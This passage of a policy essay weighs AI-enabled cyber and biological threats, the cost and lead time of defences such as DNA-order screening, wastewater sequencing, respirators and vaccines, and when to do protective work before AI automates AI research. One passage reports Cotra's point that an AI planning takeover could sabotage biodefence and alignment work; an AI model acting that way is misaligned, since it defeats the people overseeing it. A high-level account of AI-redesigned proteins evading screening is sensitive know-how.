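This money reaches volunteer-maintained software less reliably. Lightwell does fix open-source code but concentrates on the versions that Red Hat's business customers use. Everyone who uses a free library benefits when somebody maintains it, so each company can leave the expense to the others. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* cites a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. Nick Wellnhofer maintained libxml2, which many applications use to read and write XML, a common data format. He stepped down in 2025 after years of work for little income. Higgins's *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs* reports that in October 2026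 OpenAI researchers found a flaw in the programming language PHP that put large parts of the web at risk.

Hospitals and utilities have security budgets, but much of the harm from an attack falls on patients and customers. Suppose a water company could spend 10 on security to prevent an expected loss of 50, of which it would bear only 8. Society would gain from the spending, but the company would lose money. A regulator could require the spending, or someone else could pay part of the cost. OpenAI's subsidy is for local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, which suggests OpenAI doesn't expect them all to buy enough protection at full price. Subsidised AI could help a water company find and fix flaws, but the company would still need staff to test updates and install them without interrupting the water supply.

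The market argument is therefore strong for flaw-finding tools and large companies. It is much weaker for confirming flaws, fixing them and installing the fixes at organisations that can't pay or don't bear the full cost of an attack. Modest sums could matter there. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. If an experienced engineer costs $200,000 a year, the fund would pay for 175 years of one engineer's work, which is a lot for projects that now depend on one or two people.

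Even with funding, however, engineers need time to earn maintainers' trust. An Amazon engineer quoted by Higgins says that open source has always depended on trust, and that working with existing maintainers is the tricky part. A funder who began hiring engineers today would probably be too late to help with many of the flaws that Mythos Preview can find. But each more capable model will find flaws that the last one missed, and the same engineers could help with those. Few of them would otherwise be building forecasting systems, so at this point cyber defence competes with epistemic tools mainly for money.

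## How close are AI-enabled biological threats, and how fast can defences be put in place?

An AI system that finds a software flaw can also exploit it, but one that designs a virus needs people, materials and a laboratory to make it. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, gives this as the main reason that biological capability leads to harm less directly than cyber capability does.

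Laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, which scientists gain from practice rather than textbooks. Experiments often fail, and someone has to work out why. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with nerve gas on Tokyo trains in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons, but it made basic mistakes despite having money and time. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told 80,000 Hours that AI could help a group avoid some of those mistakes today.

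### Evidence that points both ways

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that went wrong. A question might show a photograph of a dish and list what the scientist did, and the person or model must pick every correct explanation to get the mark. About three dozen expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialisms. Moulange puts the best AI model's score in early 2025 at about 45%. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives 55–61% for the latest models in May 2026.

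These scores make it hard to argue that AI can't help with tacit knowledge. But they measure what a model knows, and users may struggle to get that knowledge out of it. In a Scale AI study, biology novices who took the test with AI help scored 28%, about half of what the models scored alone. A written test also doesn't measure manual skill in the lab.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices carry out biology tasks in a real laboratory. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. They worked without guidance for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to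 use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the success rate, about ten people in the AI group would have finished, compared with five in the other group, and that difference would still not have been statistically significant. The other results suggest that AI helped a little. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the AI group had a higher completion rate. After pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a small hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit). They planned this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished.

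One of the researchers, Joe Torres, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation, later read the participants' conversations with the models. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, they concluded that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This makes the trial less reassuring about the future, because developers can fix bad advice in the next model, even though people still need as long as ever to learn laboratory skills. Developers have released several generations of models since the trial. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have been published.

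Other AI systems design biological molecules instead of giving advice. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes how researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked. These viruses can't infect people, but they show that AI can design simple viruses that don't exist in nature.

A 2025 study in *Science* by Wittmann and colleagues matters more for defence, because it tested the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The researchers used freely available AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins so that their genetic sequences looked unfamiliar, and the screening software missed many of them. They used other software to predict which redesigned proteins would still work. Moulange points out that they never made the dangerous proteins, which would have broken international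 law. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) nevertheless describes the redesigned proteins as having kept their function.

The researchers then worked with the makers of the screening software to fix it. The updated versions were much better at detecting the proteins most likely to work, though they still missed some. Defenders could therefore close most of the gap once they knew about it. The study covered only individual proteins, and disguising a whole virus without breaking it would be harder.

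AI companies have treated the danger as close enough to act on. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards as a precaution, because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is more definite about skilled users, warning that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". However, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

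The Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy thinks current chatbots have a relatively limited effect on today's biological risk, according to Enikos' Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. According to the analysis, future models trained directly on biological data will probably be more dangerous.

### Why nobody agrees on an arrival time

To estimate when an AI-enabled biological threat will arrive, people would first have to agree on who the attacker is, what the attacker wants to make, and how much help from AI is too much. They would then need evidence of how much a model helps in a real laboratory and whether the attacker could get that model without safeguards. AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months covers cyber skills and may not hold for biology.

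SecureBio doubts there will be a single clear threshold. Models will probably gradually help more people with more steps. SecureBio's index of biological capability has risen with successive generations of models, but some newer models score lower than older ones because they refuse risky questions. A low score can therefore reflect a safeguard that someone might get around.

The most useful evidence would probably come from trials like Hong's, repeated for each new generation of models and for people with different levels of skill. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense recommends such repeatable trials, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, when newer models were already available. Nobody can ethically run a trial of the harmful task itself, and governments keep most evidence about real attempts secret. Transformer's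 *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes a more basic difficulty: experts don't know exactly why biological attacks have been so rare. Few people want to commit one, and those who do rarely have the expertise.

Published forecasts also refer to different events. In September 2026, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that he expected a "Mythos moment" for biology within a year, meaning a shock like the one Anthropic's model caused in cybersecurity. Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic during 2026 at 1–2%, close to a figure the Forecasting Research Institute had obtained from a group of experts. Both forecasts could be right, because a model might become dangerous years before anyone used it to cause a pandemic.

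The most detailed defensive plan would take roughly two and a half years. If the risk stayed at 1–2% a year, the chance of such a pandemic in that time would be about 2.5–5%. Moulange expects the annual risk to rise a lot as AI improves, so the chance could be considerably higher.

### Are people watching the wrong attackers?

Moulange thinks the field has paid too much attention to novices and not enough to more capable attackers. Many AI companies' safety frameworks focus on whether a model could help a non-expert build a known biological threat. He suspects this is partly because undergraduates are cheap and easy to recruit for trials, whereas there are few scientists with PhDs. In 2024, he and his colleagues predicted that AI would most help people with intermediate skills, because novices would fail even with help and the most capable state programmes could already do terrible things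 without it.

Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of completing some harmful project from 1% to 2%, a skilled group's from 35% to 60%, and a state programme's from 98% to 99%. These invented numbers show why the choice of measure matters. The novice has the largest relative increase, a doubling. But the skilled group gains 25 percentage points compared with the novice's one, so AI causes 25 times as many extra successes per attempt among skilled groups.

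Novices could still be the larger problem if more than 25 of them attempted an attack for every skilled group that did. Moulange's argument therefore depends on how many novices and skilled groups want to cause harm, which is hard to find out. A skilled group might also do more damage if it succeeded, which would strengthen his case.

The evidence for his view is growing but thin. He reports that in Anthropic's tests with small samples of PhD-level participants, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave little or no help in early 2025, its successor Claude Opus 4 gave more, and Claude Opus 4.5 brought people close to a level Anthropic had set beforehand as dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked several people who might have been trying to turn pathogens into weapons. Enikos reports that some suspicious requests appeared to come from state laboratories, although these also do legitimate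 research on dangerous diseases.

If Moulange is right, defences are more urgent, because capable groups may already be getting useful help. Simple restrictions are also less likely to stop these groups. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises an August 2026 RAND report that also distinguishes attackers by capability. Limits on materials and information might stop an individual with few resources, but a state could get around them and would have to be convinced that an attack wasn't worthwhile.

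*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, applies this idea to the whole of biodefence. An attacker has less to gain from releasing a pathogen if they expect the target country to detect the outbreak early, keep its hospitals running and trace the pathogen to its source. Moulange's essay *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* singles out tracing as a technology that clearly favours defenders, because it gives an attacker no new way to cause harm.

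His criticism also supports people who want better analysis first, because a government that prepares for novices might spend its money on chatbot filters when it needs better intelligence and more respirators. But that analysis requires trials with skilled scientists and information about real groups, and a forecasting system based on news reports can't supply either. So among epistemic tools, the case here is stronger for tests of AI models than for general forecasting.

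### What each defence costs and how long it takes

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity grantmaking at the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), set out the most detailed defensive plan in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Its four parts are protective equipment, buildings with clean air, early detection, and vaccines and drugs. He treats prevention, including screening DNA orders, as plan A, and the four parts as a backup that would keep society running while scientists looked for a cure.

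Many experts think biology favours attackers, partly because attacks are cheap. Snyder-Beattie notes that the United States spent well over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine after the September 11 attacks, while a scientist made a related animal virus for about $100,000. But he thinks comparing these costs is a mistake if a country is willing to pay for protection, because every pathogen has to get into a human body and none can get through a wall or a good enough filter.

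The table gives his targets, mostly from *The Four Pillars*, a written version of the plan, and adds screening. The dates assume a concerted effort and are not predictions.

| Defence | Cost | Lead time | Step that is hard to hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Paid mostly by suppliers and their customers | Over a year for new American rules | Getting every supplier to take part |
| Early detection | Under about $100 million a year | End of 2027 | Waiting until enough people are infected |
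| Respirators for critical American workers | Under $500 million | End of 2027 | Making and delivering them before an outbreak |
| Emergency methods for cleaning indoor air | $5–10 million a year for research | End of 2027 | Testing in real buildings |
| Vaccines and drugs | Over $1 billion for 300 million smallpox doses | A goal of 100 days for a new vaccine | Trials and manufacturing |

#### Screening DNA orders

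Screening can stop an attacker from buying dangerous DNA even if an AI system has explained how to use it. The cost is mainly software and staff to investigate doubtful orders. Engineers can update software fairly quickly, as they did after the *Science* study, but rules take longer. In 2025, the Trump administration called for a revised federal screening framework within 90 days, but the government did not impose new rules on ordering synthetic DNA until 2026. Homeland Security News Wire says the rules drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts.

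Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want DNA suppliers to check their customers, and to judge sequences by what they would do in the body as well as by whether they resemble a known threat. They also want to regulate machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves. An attacker can get around even good rules by finding one supplier that doesn't follow them. Feldman and Feldman (2025) argue in *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat—But It Can Outpace Them* that nobody can reliably tell whether an entirely new protein is harmful from its sequence alone. Scientists may have to test it in a laboratory, which no supplier could do for every order.

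#### Detecting outbreaks early

Hospitals usually notice a new disease when patients arrive with symptoms that doctors can't explain. This could be far too late for a disease like HIV, which typically causes no severe symptoms for eight to ten years. The Nucleic Acid Observatory instead sequences the genetic material in wastewater from more than 20 American sites, looking for any virus that shouldn't be there. Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of 2025 it would be able to detect a new pathogen once about 1% of a population had caught it. He called that "not very good" and wants to reach 0.1%.

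If infections doubled every three days, they would take about 17 days to rise from 1% to half the population, and about 27 days from 0.1%. Detecting the virus at 0.1% instead of 1% would therefore give ten more days of warning. But it would require about ten times as much sequencing, and each further ten days would require another tenfold increase. Better software can help pick out an unusual sequence, but only if the virus is already in the sample.

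Snyder-Beattie doesn't expect wastewater sequencing to contain an ordinary outbreak. It is most valuable against a disease that spreads without symptoms, which might otherwise go undetected for years. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a permanent fund for monitoring, because a system that loses its budget between pandemics can't detect the next one.

#### Protective equipment

Snyder-Beattie prefers elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubbery masks with replaceable filters. They let in about 1% of particles, and some models also filter exhaled breath. If two people both wear one of those models, only about one in 10,000 particles (1% of 1%) passes between them, which he thinks would stop even measles.

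A respirator now costs around $50, and he is reasonably confident of reaching $10. At that price, a respirator that lasts 20 years in storage, as current tests suggest, would cost 50 cents per person per year. *The Four Pillars* gives a more cautious storage life of over ten years, which could double the annual cost. It sets a US target of 30 million respirators for the people who run power plants, water systems and hospitals, but cites estimates that 12 to 45 million such workers would need protection, so 30 million might not be enough.

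Factories can't make tens of millions of respirators in the first days of an outbreak, so most of the work has to happen beforehand. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra favours early stockpiles for the same reason. The plan also depends on people wearing the respirators properly for long shifts. Beards break the seal, moisture builds up inside, and healthcare workers find it hard to talk through them. When he gave the interview, Snyder-Beattie had not yet worn one for a full working week, although his team planned to try.

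#### Cleaner indoor air

People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep. In an ordinary pandemic, most could do so safely at home, and cleaner air would mainly help in crowded places such as hospitals. Cleaner air would matter much more if the pathogen survived outdoors. Of such pathogens, Snyder-Beattie worries most about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that are built from mirror images of life's normal molecules and that immune systems might not recognise.

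Ultraviolet lamps could kill germs in occupied rooms, but he doesn't think they could be installed everywhere within two years. He is more hopeful about materials that already exist in large amounts. One is triethylene glycol, a chemical used in natural gas processing that kills germs as an invisible vapour. It cut airborne germs about 10,000-fold in favourable tests, but he expects only about a 30-fold reduction in a real building, where the air keeps moving. Households might be able to improvise filters from insulation and furnace fans.

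Most of this has so far been worked out only in theory. The research budget in the table would pay for a tested guidebook, not for equipping every building. Researchers would have to find out whether ordinary people could seal a room well enough and whether breathing the vapour for months was safe. More computing power would not shorten a six-month exposure study.

#### Vaccines and drugs

A vaccine could end a pandemic instead of only slowing it. The COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year to develop, and health organisations now aim for 100 days. Snyder-Beattie compares this target with the spread of the omicron variant, which infected about 80% of China's population within six weeks. A vaccine that took 100 days would have arrived about eight weeks after most people had been infected.

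AI may help most with designing a treatment, which is the fastest part of the process. Feldman and Feldman want the United States to be able to design a treatment in days, make it in weeks and distribute it before an outbreak becomes a crisis. If design took ten of the 100 days, an AI system that did it instantly would still leave 90 days of testing, approval and manufacturing. They therefore recommend standby factories, stockpiles of raw materials and a faster route to emergency approval. All of these need money and officials' attention before anyone knows what the disease will be.

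Some pathogens may also resist any vaccine that can be developed quickly. Scientists have been trying to develop an HIV vaccine for 40 years. Snyder-Beattie hopes that AI will eventually design many drugs at once against a new pathogen, but he doesn't think that is possible within his timeframe of two and a half years.

Moulange adds that a new tool helps only if the right people use it. Researchers often claim that their AI system will speed up vaccine development but don't check whether vaccine developers need it. He suggests running trials to measure how much AI helps biodefence experts, like those that measure how much it helps novices.

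#### Who is paying for this work?

Snyder-Beattie estimates that fewer than 100 people work full-time on strategies for the worst biological catastrophes. When he gave the interview, he knew of nobody working full-time on improvised clean rooms. Red Hat and IBM have put 20,000 engineers on securing open-source software. If emergency air-cleaning methods work, one more person or a few million dollars would therefore probably make a much bigger difference to developing them than to finding software flaws.

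Governments and AI companies have started to spend more. In late 2026, Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. But its purpose is to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon, neither of which would add to stockpiles of respirators.

### Which defences need a correct forecast?

Some of these defences work against almost any pathogen that spreads through the air. A respirator filters an unknown virus as well as a familiar one, and sequencing can reveal a virus nobody had thought to look for. Other defences work only if someone has predicted the threat correctly. A stockpile of smallpox vaccine is useless against influenza, and software that compares DNA orders with a list depends on what is on the list. Standby factories fall in between, because they can start production after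 scientists have identified the pathogen.

*The Four Pillars* argues against relying on lists of pathogens to defend against an intelligent attacker. More than 1,500 known pathogens can infect people, and an attacker could choose one that nobody had prepared for or alter one to resist an existing vaccine. Most lists would also have left out mirror bacteria, which few biologists took seriously until recently.

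Good forecasting could more than double the value of a vaccine programme. Suppose ten families of virus are equally likely to cause the next pandemic, and a government can afford to prepare vaccines for two. It has a 20% chance of preparing for the right one. If better analysis reliably narrowed the candidates to four, that chance would rise to 50% for the same money.

A forecast would be much less useful for deciding whether to stockpile respirators. Thirty million respirators at $10 each would cost $300 million, or $15 million a year over 20 years, excluding storage and delivery. Carl Shulman estimates that COVID-19 did more than $10 trillion of damage. If the stockpile prevented a thousandth of that in a severe pandemic, it would pay for itself as long as the annual chance of one was above 0.15%. Moulange's estimate of that chance is about ten times higher. A forecast that moved the estimate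 from 1% to 0.5%, or to 5%, would not change the decision, so its value of information would be zero.

Even these broad defences depend on predictions that the most dangerous pathogens will spread through the air, that people will take the threat seriously enough to wear masks, and that the rest of society will keep working. Snyder-Beattie concedes that the plan could fail if a biological attack coincided with a nuclear war or an AI-run cyberattack. A cyberattack that cut off electricity would stop the fans that clean the air and disrupt the delivery of masks, so a country that relies on his plan also needs to protect its power grid.

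## Which of this work can wait for more capable AI?

Factories have to make respirators before an outbreak, but a future AI system might write a better forecasting program in a week than a team of engineers could write this year. If so, engineers who start now will have wasted much of their effort. This suggests putting off work that AI will soon do cheaply and concentrating on the work it will do worst.

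Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the foundation where Snyder-Beattie works, made this argument in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025.

### Cotra's plan for crunch time

Cotra expects AI systems to automate AI research some time before they become uncontrollably powerful. She calls the period in between "crunch time" and thinks it might last about 12 months by default. AI companies would then have an enormous supply of automated researchers, and competition would push them to use nearly all of it to build even better AI. Cotra wants as much of this labour as possible to go into protection instead. For example, AI systems could work on alignment, patch software, improve biological defences and help people find compromises. She would much rather society took ten or 20 years over the transition, but she thinks a large part of the reason for taking longer would be to do this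 protective work.

The plan assumes that crunch time would last at least six months to a year even without a drastic slowdown, and that people would notice it approaching. If AI became vastly superhuman within days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect anything. The plan could also fail if the first AI systems to automate AI research were good at nothing else, because they might discover how to build a superintelligence without ever having been useful for biodefence.

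Cotra thinks people should start early on anything that inherently takes a long time, such as stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines or building social consensus. For example, the United States and China might one day agree to slow AI development and spend the time on safety. AI could work out the details of such a treaty during crunch time, but leaders would first have to think of asking for one, and she expects an unfamiliar idea to take years to reach that point. Officials from both countries would also still have to meet and agree. Her argument therefore gives priority to some biological defence work and some coordination work.

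She also warns that AI may not be very good at some of the intellectual work people hope to leave to it, including epistemics, moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design. In 2025, AI was already speeding up her friends' machine-learning research, but it helped much less with her own work, which included deciding on grants. Like Finnveden, she expects AI to improve fastest where feedback is quick. Training a model to run a year-long project with thousands of people is much harder than training one to write policy papers that readers like.

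People could respond to this weakness by preparing data and tests that would help AI learn policy design, instead of doing all the design themselves now. Cotra hopes that during crunch time, AI systems that are good at AI research could also help improve AI's weaker skills. But that would take up part of a short period, and better AI skills wouldn't be enough on their own to stockpile masks.

People may also be unable to trust the work of more capable AI. Cotra points out that an AI system planning to take over would have a reason to sabotage biodefence and epistemic tools as well as alignment research. If people checked everything it did, they would lose some of the speed that made waiting attractive.

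### What automated R&D would change

Forethought is more optimistic about building epistemic tools late. *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that once compute can produce large amounts of R&D, anyone willing to use enough of it could build strong tools quickly. The remaining limits would be adoption, trust and the lack of known right answers to check the tools against.

Forethought and Cotra disagree less than they seem to. Forethought is most confident about forecasting, and it has doubts like Cotra's about conceptual research, which resembles the moral philosophy on her list.

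Faster engineering may not be enough. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a forecasting tool takes 12 months to engineer and a ministry then needs another 12 months to test it and train its staff. If AI made the engineering ten times as fast, the total would fall from 24 months to 13.2, which is still too long for a 12-month crunch time. Even instant engineering would leave the 12 months of testing and training.

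But if the ministry had already used an earlier version, it might need only three months to check the new one, and the whole process would take 4.2 months. Someone would have to build the earlier version now, but it could be fairly crude, and most of the engineering could wait. A respirator stockpile can't be sped up in this way. If designing it took three months and manufacturing it took 24, the same AI help would cut the total only from 27 months to 24.3.

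Data collection can't always wait either. As AI does more of the R&D, any step that still needs people will take up a larger share of the time and cost. Forethought therefore suggests gathering human judgements about what wise decisions look like, and recording researchers' discussions so that AI can later learn how researchers work. An organisation that wants ten years of recordings has to start ten years before it needs them, however much compute it can buy later.

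Forethought also suggests designing ways for AI systems to generate their own training data, for example by competing against copies of themselves. Future systems might invent these methods themselves, but there may be a period when they could learn a lot from a good method but couldn't yet invent one.

The case for postponing engineering may not apply to tools that track misinformation. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, which Forethought thinks responsible organisations are more likely to have. If this work were automated, the main requirement would be compute, which propagandists can buy as easily as newspapers can. Since people may keep using whichever tool they trust first, responsible organisations have a reason to start before they lose their advantage.

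### Will the work last?

Some tasks that people could do now would produce results that soon become worthless. In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests leaving to companies what they will build better and avoiding work that more compute will make obsolete. The second suggestion comes from the "bitter lesson", the observation that AI methods that use more computing power tend to beat those that rely on human knowledge.

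A developer might program a forecasting system to begin every forecast by checking how often similar events have happened. Finnveden expects future systems to use such information flexibly, without a fixed sequence of steps, so this programming probably wouldn't last. He also advises against working on agents that can carry out longer tasks, because companies already have huge incentives to build them.

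His proposal to study long-range forecasting with models trained only on old documents does better on this test. One way to produce such models is to train on documents in date order. A developer must choose this order before starting an expensive training run, and is unlikely to do so unless smaller trials show that it won't make the model worse. Those trials could be run now. His proposed experiments on which arguments lead people to the truth also pass the test.

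Finnveden was writing about epistemic tools, but his test also applies to cyber and biological defences. A new program for finding software flaws would probably fail it, because general models keep getting better at finding flaws and companies pay for the service. A stockpile of respirators passes, since compute can't replace the masks and few customers buy protection against a pandemic that may never come. Work with overloaded open-source maintainers partly passes, because AI may soon write most of the fixes but a maintainer's trust in an engineer would last.

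He doesn't treat the test as absolute. People who build a short-lived tool gain skills that help them build the next one faster. This makes a prototype easier to justify than years spent perfecting the tool.

### Ord's reasons for acting early or late

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a more general way to sort these tasks in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). His main reason for waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what work will help, so early researchers may solve the wrong problem. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

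He also gives four reasons to do some things early:

- Course setting means finding out whether current efforts are going in the wrong direction. A funder who learns that novices are not the main biological threat can use that knowledge in every later grant.
- Self-improvement includes lasting gains in skill or organisation. A ministry that learns to score forecasts gets more use out of every later forecasting tool.
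- Growth means using today's work to obtain more labour or money later, for example by recruiting biosecurity researchers who then recruit others.
- Serial depth is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. A vaccine developer can't begin a large trial until a smaller one has shown that the vaccine is safe enough.

Ord recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth in the following decade, and more work on specific risks after that. But he assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey in which experts' median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers.

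His factors carry different weights if crunch time could begin within a few years. A movement that grew by 20% a year would be about 237 times as large after 30 years, if it could sustain that rate, but only 1.44 times as large after two. Growth therefore has much less time to compound. Nearsightedness is also a weaker reason to wait, because people can now test the AI systems they are worried about.

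Serial depth, the number of steps that must be done one after another, becomes much more important. Ord was less certain about this factor than about the others, partly because his examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. That seemed short compared with 30 years, but it may now be all the time available. Adding AI labour can speed up serial work only to a limited extent, even when the work is purely intellectual. As Cotra notes, a hundred AI systems working on a deep theoretical problem may all have to wait for one of them to find the first insight before any can look for the second.

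### How much AI research AI already does

The most detailed figures come from the developers. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it doesn't account for the code's quality.

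In March, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much AI had increased their output. The median answer was about fourfold, which the company thinks was somewhat too high. People can easily misjudge how much AI helps them. Cotra mentioned a trial by METR, a group that tests AI capabilities, in which software developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. The trial used older models, but it shows why researchers need to measure output, not just ask about it.

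Another Anthropic experiment is closer to what Cotra has in mind. Researchers gave a team of AI agents the open safety problem of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The strong model did worse with weak supervision alone than when it learned from correct answers, and the researchers measured how much of that gap the agents could close. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

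However, the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The experiment therefore supports both handing research to AI and preparing tests beforehand. Nobody has an equally clear way to score arms-control policies.

In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such estimates and using AI to rate AI's work could bias them.

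In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also counts 3.1 days of agent work for each human workday, but according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, people still decide what needs doing and the agents take on limited parts of it.

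It is unclear how much all this speeds up AI progress. Todd judges in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up dangerous capabilities more than safety research. The developers' figures are good evidence that AI can take over much of the engineering behind a new tool, but they are weaker evidence that crunch time has begun and little help in estimating how long it would last.

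### If crunch time is shorter or longer

In the earlier example, a ministry could adopt a new forecasting tool in 4.2 months if it had experience with such tools, but would take 13.2 months if it didn't. If crunch time lasted six months, only the experienced ministry would have the new tool in time. If it lasted two years, both ministries would, but the respirators would still arrive slightly too late. If it lasted only a few weeks, neither ministry would get the new tool in time, so only tools and defences already in use would help.

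A much longer crunch time would make waiting safer. Governments could see which dangers were real before choosing defences, and factories would have time to make those defences. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki wants a voluntary slowdown, which might lengthen crunch time. But anyone who postpones work because they expect a slowdown will have little ready if it never comes. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan their combined work around this uncertainty.

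### Would anyone provide the AI labour?

Postponing work also makes sense only if someone does it later. Cotra thinks the most likely reason her plan would fail is that AI companies won't redirect enough labour. The companies say they will use AI to make AI safer, but she doesn't think they have made firm commitments about how much labour they will devote to this. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety.

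Anthropic's current share is much higher than that. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in one week of July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety work. For R&D driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative, and some safety research needs more human expertise than compute. But that week lacked the competitive pressure Cotra expects in crunch time. Making AI safer is also only one part of her plan, and the figures don't show how much compute Anthropic would give to vaccine research or treaty verification.

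Governments could try to make the switch happen. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes setting thresholds for automated AI research that could pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and talent into AI applications, safety research or making society more resilient. Cotra doubts that a rule requiring companies to use a fixed share of their compute for safety would be easy to enforce, because regulators would need deep technical knowledge to tell what counted as safety research.

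Charities and governments might instead buy AI labour themselves. Cotra expects this to be possible at the start of crunch time, because companies with close rivals have to sell their best products. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) fits her expectation. It found that the top four companies' models were only 22 points apart on a rating system like the one used in chess. By the standard chess formula, that gap means people would prefer the highest-rated model to the fourth about 53% of the time.

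But these ratings come from people comparing models' answers, so they don't directly measure how well the models do research. They also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff, for example, were using Mythos Preview in March, before the company announced it in April. Cotra worries that a company might charge too much for its best model, or hide it to stay ahead. A company may also restrict a model because it is dangerous, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and a biosecurity charity might then be unable to use it even if the charity could pay.

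Open-weight models would be a partial substitute. If they trailed the best models by four to seven months in general research, as AISI estimates they do in cyber skills, outsiders who relied on them could miss most or all of a six-month crunch time.

The case for waiting also depends on price. Suppose a charity has $1 million, enough to pay five engineers $200,000 each for a year. If AI could later do the same work for a tenth of the cost, the charity could wait and get the work of 50 engineers for the same money. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has drawn attention to an argument that growing demand for AI could make compute ten or more times as expensive, which would cancel the saving.

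Cotra suggests that foundations protect themselves by investing in chips or in companies such as Nvidia, whose shares would probably rise with the price of compute. If the charity's investments also grew tenfold, it could still afford the work of 50 engineers. The investments wouldn't help if no company would sell the charity a good enough model.

A foundation would also need to be able to spend the money quickly. At Cotra's foundation, a junior employee usually finds a possible grant, and two to four layers of staff then consider it. She thinks a billion-dollar purchase of AI labour might need a different process, which the foundation could start designing now. She also wants governments to remove the rules that make adopting AI harder for them than for the companies they regulate.

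### Which tasks could AI shorten?

The table sorts tasks from both sides by how much AI labour would shorten them. Most placements are inferences from the arguments above, and they depend on people having access to AI systems they trust.

| Task | Kind of work | Would AI labour shorten it? | What to do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering a forecasting system | Epistemic | Greatly | Build prototypes and leave most improvements until later |
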